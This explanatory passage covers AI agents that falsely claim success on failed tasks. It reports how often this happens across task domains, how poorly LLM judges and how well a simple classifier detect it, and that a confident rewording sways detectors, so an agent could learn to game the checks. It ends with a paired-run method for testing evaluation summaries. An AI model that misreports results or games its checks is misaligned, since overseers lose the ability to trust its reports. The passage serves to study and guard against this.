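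| Tasks | Failed runs | Share in which the agent claimed success |
|---|---|---|
| Airline customer service | 393 | 45% |
| Retail customer service | 895 | 47% |
| Telecom customer service | 442 | 3% |
| Personal apps | 1,879 | 76% |

In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could check the result independently, which may have discouraged false claims. But only these tasks had such a check, and they may also differ from the rest in other ways. The figure for personal apps covers only two agent designs that sometimes admitted failure, and leaves out runs in which the agent reported no status.

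Advani then tested whether five models from 2024 and 2025 could tell false successes from real ones in the customer-service runs. The score was the chance that a judge found a random false success more suspicious than a random real one, so guessing would give 50%. The best result under any of the instructions tried was from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 64% without the agent's closing message and 58% with it. Removing the message helped four of the five judges, though mostly only slightly. Giving the judges the full task specification did not solve the problem.

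A simple classifier based on words and pairs of words scored about 83% on new tasks. When the classifier and Sonnet each flagged 10% of runs, the classifier found 72% of the false successes and Sonnet found 13%, but half of the classifier's flags were false alarms. Advani also rewrote admissions of failure in a confident style, which changed the verdicts of both detectors and judges in about 20% to 25% of cases. An agent trained against such a classifier might therefore learn to change its wording instead of doing the task better.

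Newer models may do much better if they check claims one by one. Yang, He and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to build a detector that compares each claim in a report with the record of the run. Its instructions cover misreported observations, evidence credited to the wrong source, overstated success and faulty explanations. Its F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful reports averaged 93%. The same model scored about 13 points lower when the researchers gave it the same records and simply asked whether the report contained any unfaithful claims. The tasks differ from Advani's, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

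Leaving out the agent's account, as WebJudge does, prevents it from swaying the judge, but would also hide the violation in run E, which is the agent's false statement. It would be better to have code copy the agent's claim word for word and put the logged action that supports it alongside. If the log contains no such action, the code should note that in the summary.

### Testing a summary with pairs of runs

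A developer can use paired runs, as Mohammadi did, to test a summary before using it to train an agent:

1. Take a clean run, change one thing that should affect the verdict, such as moving the backup after the deletions, and replay the rest.
2. Summarise both runs with the system that will produce the real summaries.
3. Check whether the summaries differ on the point that changed. If a model writes them, summarise each run several times, because the wording will vary anyway.
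4. Have the judge score each summary separately, and calculate paired discrimination over many pairs. If the judge normally compares two runs, show each pair in both orders.
5. Repeat the test with a harmless change, such as deleting the old files by date instead of alphabetically. The verdict should stay the same.

The results show what needs fixing:

| Do the summaries show the change? | Does the judge prefer the clean run? | What to do |
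|---|---|---|
| No | No | Add the missing evidence to the summary |
| Yes | No | Change the judge or its instructions, or add a separate check |
| No | Yes | Look for chance variation or an accidental clue in the summaries |
| Yes | Yes | Keep the summary for this fault and test the next one |

Each kind of fault needs its own set of pairs, since a summary that preserves the order of events may still omit a failed attempt. If the judge gets all 20 pairs right, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. With 60 pairs, all judged correctly, the limit falls to about 5%. The test covers only faults that somebody thought of, so when a new one appears in a real run, the developer should make pairs for it too.
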